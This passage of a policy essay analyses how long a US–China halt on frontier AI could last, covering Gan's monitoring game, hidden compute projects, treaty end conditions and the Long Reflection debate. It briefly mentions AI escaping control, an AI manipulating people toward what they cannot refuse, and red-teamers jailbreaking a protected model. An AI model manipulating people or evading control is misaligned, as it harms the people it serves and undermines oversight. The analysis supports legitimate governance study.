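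Meanwhile, capable AI is spreading through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no agreement could recall. Most of these models are Chinese. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, and called this a security risk. Some months earlier, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that open-weight models might match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The American government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism.

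Plan A would stop companies from releasing new open-weight models after 2030 and rely on research transparency to spread the technology instead. Alexander worries that governments might adopt the ban without the transparency, which would concentrate power in fewer companies. He also thinks an American ban on hosting Chinese models would achieve little, whereas the Chinese government could stop its companies from producing them. The United States therefore needs China's help even to control the AI that Americans use, and access to advanced chips is an obvious thing for China to ask for in return.

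## How long a halt could last

An agreement between the United States and China would have to survive new governments, a growing supply of chips, better algorithms and each side's suspicion that the other was cheating. How long it lasted would matter for health as well as safety, because new drugs can take ten years or more to reach patients. People who favor a halt disagree about whether it could last that long.

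### What happened to earlier agreements

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers arms control the clearest precedent for a halt. The first START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994, and its successor, New START, expired in 2026. Apart from a gap of about a year between the treaties, the limits lasted three decades, through five changes of American president. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, which had little to do with whether the limits were working.

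The nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years. It took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. The Senate had ratified the START treaties but not the Iran deal, which made the deal easier for a new president to leave.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a more hopeful example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Nearly every country joined in phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the agreement is still in force. But a country that secretly makes a banned refrigerant earns some money and gains no power over its rivals. A few hidden missiles would not have let Russia or the United States win a nuclear war either, because both kept enough weapons to retaliate. A secret AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage, so an AI agreement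 would probably be harder to sustain than the Montreal Protocol or the nuclear arms agreements.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its own agreement to be very stable. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that its analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, and these would be the chances of the agreement surviving intact:

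| Length of the agreement | Chance that it survives intact |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 72% |
| 10 years | 52% |
| 20 years | 27% |
| 30 years | 14% |

The real risk would vary. Officials might learn to trust the system, or a crisis over Taiwan might end the halt in a week. Still, anyone who accepts the 48% figure should doubt that a halt would succeed if it needed to last 30 years.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A. If every failed agreement led back to today's conditions, which he thinks carry a risk above 50%, breakdowns alone would produce a risk of at least 24%. The two estimates could both be right if many of the failures were partial and governments could repair them, or if the race that followed were safer than today's because of what researchers had learned. The estimates may also come from different people, since Kokotajlo's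 co-authors have their own figures for the risk.

Friedman thinks the AI Futures Project pays too much attention to monitoring and too little to power. Both governments could fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who should keep the technological lead. Inspectors can detect a broken promise, but they can't give a government a reason to keep its promise after its leaders or relative strength change. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back. He would also want domestic laws that could survive a new administration.

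The Iran deal is good evidence for Friedman's view because it failed while the inspections were working. START is evidence against taking that view too far. Rivals who distrusted each other kept its limits through many elections, probably because both still gained from them. Friedman's narrower agreement might last longer than Plan A, but it would leave more AI development unrestricted, so keeping it in force would be less of an achievement.

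### How a growing supply of chips makes cheating easier

Even if neither government changed its mind, an agreement could become harder to enforce each year. Gan, who teaches at Texas A&M University, shows why with a model of two countries that have stopped developing more capable AI. One is six months behind the other. The gap stays the same as long as both comply, but the leading country would have less and less time to respond to cheating.

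The calculation starts with how quickly the follower could catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused. It would make some progress through its own research and some by learning from the leader's more advanced work, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the gap is G, the follower's own research advances at a steady speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, then

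catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

Gan's main example also lets the follower's own research speed up. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag, because it covers the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research at twice the original speed. It catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.74 months. Comparing the two countries' AI systems would not reveal this change, because the gap between them stays the same.

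The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its program. Gan's main example assumes the leader can restart immediately, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

### What it would cost to deter cheating

Whether a shorter window ends the agreement depends on what each country could gain by cheating. Gan assigns these payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
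|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, which they split equally unless one cheats successfully and takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and developing AI subtracts 0.8. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and successful cheating is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

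If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it goes back to racing, and both countries get 1.0. The leader's threat to resume racing is credible because it would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a secret project, in findings per month. The chance that a project stays hidden for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheating country gets 1.0 for certain and another 2.2 if it stays hidden, so it does at least as well by complying when

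1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging this gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so halving the window w doubles the monitoring m that the countries need. Gan uses 0.383 to measure how tempting it is to cheat.

In Gan's model, each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces that gain by 27m. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can hold only while the rate it requires, 0.383/w, is below that limit, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it 18.9 months into the pause.

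| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still do enough monitoring to deter cheating. But each country would be left with a payoff of 0.70, so it would rather race and get 1.0.

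Even while the agreement holds, it provides weak security. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only about a 32% chance of uncovering a secret project in time. That is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds, because it would expect to gain nothing by cheating, but a leader who cheated anyway would have about a 68% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the countries are willing to pay for even at the start. Most governments would probably want better protection, so their agreement might end earlier than Gan's example suggests, or never begin.

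### What would give the agreement more time

Gan varies the example to see what changes the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
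| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it lowers the risk of global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries will pay for more monitoring. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, so the agreement can hold until month 25.5. The countries would have to check that both were doing the research, but the inspectors verifying the pause might be able to do that too.

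With half-price monitoring, the agreement survives past month 31.8 because the example's pause lasts 36 months, which leaves too little time for a secret project to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Cheaper monitoring thus adds at least a year in this example, which is a good reason to fund the verification research that IFP and Amodo recommend.

The results are discouraging for countries with similar amounts of compute. A follower with less compute than the leader relies heavily on diffusion, which fades as the gap narrows, but a follower with equal compute can close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months through its own research. At Gan's original monitoring cost, two equally matched countries could not sustain an agreement, but at half that cost they could at least begin one.

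### Whether Plan A's five years would be too long

Gan presents the model as a test for agreements like Plan A, whose 60-month pause would last well past any of the dates above. But Gan's compute assumption is probably too severe for the late 2030s. Compute quadruples every year in the example, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Davidson's Forethought paper cites the AI Futures Project's own projection of even slower growth from 2034 to 2040, between about 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year.

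These growth rates make a large difference. The figures below, which Gan did not publish, come from refitting the example to slower growth while keeping the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the payoffs:

| Growth of compute | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 4-fold a year (Gan) | 18.9 |
| 2.6-fold a year (Epoch AI) | About 26 |
| 1.6-fold a year (middle of Plan A's range) | About 51 |

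Plan A would come close to passing the test on these terms. But by 2035 China would no longer be a follower with much less compute, because the plan deliberately lets other countries catch up. Davidson reports that in the scenario the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If a 12-month lead is decisive and compute grows 1.6-fold a year, Gan's formula for two equal countries gives a pause of a little over two and a half years. Spreading AI widely would therefore make a long pause harder to enforce.

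Davidson fears that the response window could be far shorter. He thinks that by 2040, a country with millions of expert-level AIs could reach superintelligence in less than a day. Gan instead measures how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If a country had one day to respond, Gan's formula would require monitoring to be about 200 times cheaper. Software that continuously monitored every data center might achieve that, but human inspectors could not.

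The AI Futures Project would rely on the threat of destroying data centers, which Larsen and his co-authors call mutually assured compute destruction. Gan's game does not include this threat. It could deter cheating more effectively than the threat of a return to racing, since a country caught cheating would lose its chips. But Davidson thinks a delay of a few days in detecting the violation or deciding how to respond could be fatal. A country that merely suspected its rival might also act first. Friedman adds that placing data centers where a rival can destroy them could encourage sabotage or a hasty attack during a false alarm.

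### How far to trust the dates

Gan's model supports the claim that response time shrinks as compute grows much better than it supports the specific dates in the example, which are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control, and that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative. Several other inputs, including the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

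The result also depends on treating the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the follower then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level in the model first, at month 39.6. Unless the follower could use its temporary lead decisively, for example by disabling the leader's program, its catch-up time is a poor guide to how long the agreement can last.

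A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't always help the agreement last. Gan's simulation of a race gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to race is no longer believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable again. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk of unpaced development is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

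The two countries can fail to cooperate even when all of Gan's conditions hold, because an outcome in which both race is always stable too. Gan considers one decision at a time and leaves out false alarms, secret evidence and the chance to renew the agreement. Repeated renewals could make the agreement last longer, since each country would have future cooperation to lose, but false alarms could end it sooner.

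### Hidden projects

A country might also hide some chips when the agreement begins and use them for years. Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects that a secret effort with about 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion and give its owner a decisive advantage. This is partly why he wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

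Some readers found the estimate surprisingly long. In the scenario, an unrestricted race would be about a year from superintelligence when the halt begins, and one reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to finish that year's work. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the hidden project would have far fewer chips. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research.

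A shortage of chips matters less if algorithms improve. The legal research fleet of 2029 is about 200 times as large as the hidden one. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes, the hidden chips could do the work that the legal fleet could do in 2029 after about five years. The AI Futures Project's longer estimate therefore depends on slowing the progress in algorithms that a hidden project can use.

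The project's members plan to get most improvements from larger training runs, because reading about a data center isn't enough to copy it. They also expect better lie detectors and monitoring technology to make them confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. But those tools don't exist yet, and they would be most useful in the early years, when both governments would still be learning how to run the agreement.

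One reader pointed out that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. A hidden project that needed ten years would then have to smuggle in replacements, giving inspectors another chance to find it. This makes the slow estimate more plausible, at least if governments control the chip factories well.

How long a halt could last also depends on when the agreement begins. A member of the team told a reader that hidden projects would be much more worrying if it began after AI could automate programming, because a hidden project could use copies of that AI to do its research. Waiting for stronger political support would therefore make cheating easier, even though it would also make the agreement easier to sign.

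### Whether researchers should publish better algorithms

Plan A's requirement that AI companies publish their research would also give useful ideas to anyone operating in secret. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centers would then no longer be enough. The critic quoted Byrnes, who thinks progress toward AGI depends on researchers experimenting with small models and sharing the results. He expects that tens of thousands of groups or people could use a new approach once it was known.

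The critic would punish researchers for sharing new methods and ban people from founding AI companies or investing more in existing ones. This goes further than the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would restrict particular kinds of research. Supporters of Plan A reply that the plan does slow progress in algorithms, since regulators can forbid companies from using a dangerous method even after it is published. They also expect less research, because a company that has to publish a discovery can't keep the profits for itself.

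The critic doubted this last point, because many of the field's advances came from ideas that people gave away. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Another reader added that companies still benefit from being first, even if they can't keep a method secret.

The more important disagreement is about how much hardware a new algorithm needs. One defender of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. Some methods work only in very large models, and others require more training tasks than a small group could build. A member of the AI Futures Project likewise thinks sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute have been rare. He would worry more if someone showed that Plan A would make people search harder for such breakthroughs.

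If the 90% figure is right, small groups would fall behind quickly. At the full threefold rate, the computation they need would fall 100-fold in a little over four years. If they could use only a tenth of that progress, measured in years of improvement, the same fall would take about 42 years. However, the 90% figure is one person's rough estimate, and an average offers little protection against a single unusual discovery.

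Davidson points out another drawback of publication. Under Plan A, companies can discover and publish methods that regulators then ban. Over the years, the banned methods would build up into a public list of ways to make AI more capable. A country that abandoned the agreement could start using all of them at once, without having done any secret research.

Secrecy would avoid some of these dangers but would also remove the outside scrutiny that Plan A is meant to allow. One reader noted that a government can publish research later but can't make people forget it. That is a strong argument for first disclosing the research only to inspectors and safety researchers, then more widely if the methods turn out to need large data centers.

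Enforcement would be difficult under either policy. Another reader imagined an Indian company publishing a training method meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics suspect that the method also made the model more intelligent, but standard tests don't show it and the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Regulators in other countries would have to decide whether the company had broken the agreement, which is much harder than counting chips, while also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and pollution.

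### Limiting the supply of chips

Some people would therefore rely mainly on restricting hardware. A staff member at Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, worked on the scenario but prefers a version in which governments stop most new data centers. Researchers could still improve algorithms, but much more slowly, because they would have fewer chips for experiments. The staff member thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many situations.

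The proposal resembles Davidson's alternative to Plan A. A member of the AI Futures Project called the Lightcone version one of about five plans that compete with the project's own plan. Larsen has said that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms. Limiting compute would also stop the process that shortens the response window in Gan's model. If neither country's compute grew and a secret project's algorithms did not improve, the project would need as long to catch up in the tenth year as in the first.

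Algorithmic progress is the weak point of the 15-to-30-year estimate. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after 15 years the same chips would do the work of about 14 million times as many. If a shortage of chips slowed progress so that a threefold improvement took ten years, the improvement over 15 years would be only about fivefold. The proposal therefore depends on the claim, also made by Plan A's defenders, that most algorithmic progress requires large amounts of compute.

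Fifteen extra years would be enough to take many drugs from discovery to approval, and 30 would cover most of the slow spread of present AI through the economy. But a fixed number of chips could run only so many AI doctors, tutors and laboratory assistants, so people would have to choose between these uses or find ways to run them on fewer chips. Factories would have to keep making replacements for worn-out chips, and inspectors would have to check each year that the new chips had replaced old ones.

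## Whether the time would be used well, and how the delay would end

An agreement that lasted 15 or 30 years would give people time, but it wouldn't guarantee that they used the time well. Researchers might still not know how to align a superintelligence, and the public might not have thought any harder about whether it wanted one. Governments would also have to decide when to end the halt.

### The Long Reflection and its critics

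Some philosophers would take far longer than 30 years. William MacAskill recommends many centuries of reflection before people do anything irreversible, such as locking in their values or spreading to other stars (*What We Owe the Future*, 2022, quoted in Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, 2026). The economist Robin Hanson quotes other suggestions of up to a million years in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Dai suggested "thousands or millions of years".

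Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is valuable without much agreement, so people shouldn't expect a much shorter interim period to settle it. A few decades might be enough to answer the smaller question of whether to build superintelligence and what people would need to know first.

Ord's sequence also fits AI badly, because he puts the reflection after humanity has made itself safe. One reader of *The Precipice* pointed out that people who want a superintelligence to act on their values have to understand those values fairly well before they build it. They could put off the largest questions only if the superintelligence let them change their minds later, and researchers would have to work out how to build one like that during the interim period.

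Hanson thinks a reflection lasting centuries would require a world government. Large social changes usually come from many people making similar small choices rather than from a single decision, and within a few decades they are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. He describes a similar outcome in *Our Likely Future Filter*, where an entrenched world government never lets anyone leave Earth to settle space.

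However, Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important steps. An interim period that restricts only AI fits that description, so his objection applies much less to a halt of 10 or 20 years than to the Long Reflection. The objection would be stronger if governments kept extending the halt, or if better algorithms led them to monitor ordinary computers as well.

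Some of Hanson's readers replied that a reflection needn't freeze society. One proposed forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle. That rule would forbid very little, because with unlimited resources people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Another reader imagined locking away the most dangerous tenth of technologies until two-thirds of humanity voted to release them. This proposal is closer to a capability ceiling and would leave most of life alone, but it would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI, since the same model can help design a vaccine or a weapon.

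Goldstein and Salib think a long reflection might be illiberal because free markets keep changing the world. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. They argue that people could spend those 200 years preparing for such a change only if they blocked even modest growth in the meantime.

This argument is too strong as it stands, because people can think about the future while they get richer. But very fast growth would leave them little time to understand one change before the next arrived. In Plan A, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, which would take about 180 years at 3% a year. People would be deciding about superintelligence while nearly everything else in their lives was changing too. Halting AI at today's level would give them a much calmer decade to think in.

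Goldstein and Salib also suggest that liberal societies may already be in a long reflection, since they have debated and revised their values for centuries. If so, reflection could continue during an interim period without a new institution. The main tasks would be to keep the debate open and to prevent anyone from ending it by building superintelligence first.

### Whether people's judgment would hold up

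Dai is less confident about human judgment. He once thought of people as like software with bugs, which works well except in rare cases. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations, and badly in many others. An interim period with new medicines, new kinds of work and capable AI advisers could take them outside that range.

In one discussion he gave an example of power growing faster than moral development, asking what somebody should do after finding that a computer game had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Intuitions formed by living with other humans are a poor guide to whether to shut the game down. Leaving it running isn't automatically safe either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. Plan A would raise a similar problem on a huge scale, with an AI workforce whose interests nobody yet understands.

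Dai also fears irresistible temptations and persuasive but wrong arguments, neither of which would require bad intentions. An AI sincerely trying to learn what a person likes most might end up searching for whatever that person is least able to refuse.

One critic told Dai that gut feelings protect people from bad moral arguments. If a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the critic argued, people should trust their feeling that this is wrong over the theory. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can fail at once, for example when people want to believe something, and that people sometimes trust one so strongly that they ignore the other. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses without AI.

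Deliberate manipulation may be harder to prevent than accidental harm. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the new belief, but an AI trying to protect the target has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. A person could refuse all outside contact, but would then lose the conversations through which people improve their values. Dai thinks that those who are uncertain about morality would be at a disadvantage against those with simple, fixed goals. This is worrying because a period of reflection depends on people being willing to change their minds.

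A capability ceiling would give some protection against sudden power, but less against temptation and persuasion. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list Dai began of ways AI could lead to disaster, has an October 2020 entry on persuasion tools or other narrow AI that badly damages society's collective reasoning. An August 2021 entry adds research tools that make weapons of mass destruction much cheaper. Neither danger requires superintelligence, so limited AI could harm the judgment and stability that the interim period depends on. This fits Dai's rating of "medium" for the approach's reliance on human safety.

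The entries on this list are possibilities, and the evidence from medicine suggests a different problem. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial often failed to act fully on AI warnings that experts considered sound, rather than being too easily persuaded. The trial suggests that leaders might also ignore a correct warning from an honest AI adviser about ending a halt, though a few months of routine medical work can't show how people would respond to an AI that was trying to manipulate them.

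Practice might improve this. During a long halt, people would use much the same models for years and could learn when to trust them. If the ceiling kept rising instead, they would have to start again with each new model.

### If the political mood changed

In a 2019 comment, Dai explained why he had become more pessimistic about delaying advanced AI, including through a Long Reflection. He used to think that with strong global coordination or a stable world government, humanity could take centuries or millennia to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, and he assumed that philosophers would make gradual progress and eventually agree. By 2019, he thought that moral change often happens through unstable, poorly understood social forces, including the pressure to display fashionable virtues.

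Dai's father lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to warn him to watch for another. Dai had thought it crazy to worry about this in the West, but by 2019 he no longer thought so. He feared that a society taken over by such a movement would abandon the delay and quickly build a superintelligence to make its own values permanent, even if rushing made an accident more likely.

Another commenter replied that long-term moral trends are fairly predictable, since societies have turned against slavery, torture and official racism as they have grown richer, and upheavals have mostly been temporary. Dai answered that a temporary movement could still make a permanent decision if it arose when people were able to build superintelligence, and that new technologies might keep such movements from fading as they used to.

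Dai seems to be right that a good long-term trend is not enough, but his argument is much stronger against a delay of centuries than against one of a decade. If, for illustration, an upheaval had a 1% chance each year of ending the delay in this way, the total chance would be about 10% over ten years, 39% over 50 and 87% over 200. Dai still thought a long delay might be worth trying for, because he was also pessimistic about more direct ways of building an aligned AI.

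### Whether comfort would take away the urgency

The delay could also fail by never ending. If limited AI cured several major diseases and funded an income for everyone, voters might see no reason to take another risk. Hanson predicts that people would come to like a static world, which is plausible because humans lived for most of their history in societies that changed very little.

Comfortable people could reasonably wait longer before building superintelligence, but they might also stop paying for the research that could make it safe. Judging by Gan's model of an agreement, a halt may become harder to enforce each year as the supply of chips grows. If the halt failed, a society that had neglected the research could enter a new race with more computing power than before and little more knowledge of how to use it safely.

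The results of a delay would depend heavily on how governments divide the computing power. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines several rules that the AI Futures Project has listed for slowing a leading developer. One is a pause in which all computing power serves customers. This would probably raise living standards the most in the short run, but in Gan's model safety knowledge does not grow at all during the pause.

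Another rule reserves at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. In Gan's scenario, an unregulated developer uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The rule would therefore give customers and safety researchers more computing power by taking it from research on more capable AI. Governments wouldn't have to choose between comfort and safety research in the early years, but they would have to keep the safety share from shrinking once the public lost interest.

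Computing power alone wouldn't produce good research. Companies could relabel ordinary product work as safety research to fill their quota, and talented people might leave a field that no longer seemed urgent. Requiring companies to publish the work would make relabeling easier to notice.

### How earlier treaties ended

Anyone who joined a halt would want to know how it could end, but earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed nine agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Negotiators had mostly written rules for countries that wanted to leave before the treaty achieved its purpose.

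Some of those rules worked badly. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses had no time limit, but it let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States left under this clause in 2002, saying that the treaty kept it from defending its people against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still don't recognize its departure. By contrast, no country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. A withdrawal clause is most harmful when leaving brings a military advantage, as it might with AI.

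Finke assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries that limits the computing power used to train AI. Governments would probably raise the limit in steps rather than remove it all at once. He judges possible conditions for raising it by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties:

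| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
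| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

He considers accuracy the most important of the four, followed by sovereignty, because a country that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

A fixed term is easy to verify, but its end date has no connection with whether AI has become safer. Companies that expected the limit to expire could also spend the last years preparing to develop stronger AI rapidly once it did. The record of AI incidents is easy to check too, but if limited AI causes no disasters, that is only weak evidence about the stronger AI that would follow. Somebody who wanted the limit to continue could even cause incidents on purpose.

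### Expert consensus and technical tests

Finke groups expert consensus with technical tests as ways to measure progress in preparedness, but they would fail in different ways. A council of experts could consider everything relevant, including dangers nobody foresaw when the treaty was signed. Governments might ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or worry more about unemployment than extinction. They would also be reluctant to let a few scientists decide for them, and whoever chose the scientists could influence the answer.

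Technical tests depend less on opinion. The experts could publish a list of unsolved problems, as mathematicians have done with the Millennium Prize Problems, and governments could raise the limit once researchers had solved them. One candidate is to prove mathematically that an AI meets stated safety requirements, though many developers think this is out of reach. Another is to give a full account of the concepts inside a model that explain its behavior, but researchers have not yet agreed on how to turn that into a precise test.

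Even a precise test can mislead. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the public was allowed to try, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early. Finke does not recommend relying on any of these tests alone. Companies with money at stake would also try to pass any test as cheaply as possible.

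Combining technical tests with a council's judgment seems better than using either alone. The tests could set a minimum that no council could waive, while the council could still refuse to raise the limit if a model passed for the wrong reasons. This would make it harder to end the halt by mistake, but also easier to block a justified end.

The experts would still need to know how much risk people were willing to accept. In one of Bostrom's examples, the best delay for people now alive ends when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to about 19%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would wait until it was below 1%. Two governments could therefore agree about the state of safety research and still disagree about whether to end the halt.

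### Finke's recommendation

Finke would leave the hardest decision until later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. If the countries couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

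Finke models his proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, he would impose the limits immediately and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

He would also let a country leave the agreement with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a non-member building a large data center. The fastest such center so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

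This is a sensible way to start negotiations, because governments could sign before they agreed on what makes AI safe. But since an extension also requires agreement, a country that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposed condition and wait for the halt to expire. Plan A does the opposite with its main pause, which governments can continue if researchers haven't solved alignment. That protects better against ending the pause too early, but a government satisfied with the existing balance of power could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to accept that alignment was solved.

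If governments limited only computation and kept the limit at the same number, AI would still become more capable as training methods improved. The halt would loosen every year without anyone deciding to loosen it. To prevent this, governments would need either to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, or to lower the limit regularly.

### Setting a deadline before anyone knows how fast safety research will go

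A fixed deadline is risky because nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan studies a regulator that promises both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the promised limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the speed Gan assumes, and reaching the limit would take at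 least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months in total. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as Gan assumes. The same arithmetic gives the shortest possible delay at other levels of productivity, which Gan did not publish:

| Productivity, compared with Gan's assumption | Months of safety research needed | Shortest delay |
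|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | None |
| 57% | 30 | 12 months |
| 50% | 34 | 16 months |
| 25% | 69 | About 4 years |
| 10% | 172 | About 13 years |

Real delays would have to be longer, because these figures leave no computing power for customers or for building the next model. Still, the figures show why a five-year term could be more than enough or much too short. Gan fitted the assumed productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured the actual productivity.

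To make the most of the time, Gan would have developers do safety research first and then follow the normal path of development. Computing power in the scenario quadruples every year, so a developer that started a year late could keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to continue the safety research. The plan fulfills both promises as long as research productivity is at least about 21% above the minimum any plan would need. At exactly that level, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

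Under the strictest version of this safety plan, customers would get no AI services for two years and would lose 13% of the value of those services over five years. That would hardly improve anyone's quality of life in the interim. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, a less strict version would set aside 7.5 months for it, and customers would lose about 4% over five years. Measuring that productivity would therefore help customers as well as regulators, and would be a good use of the first years of a halt.

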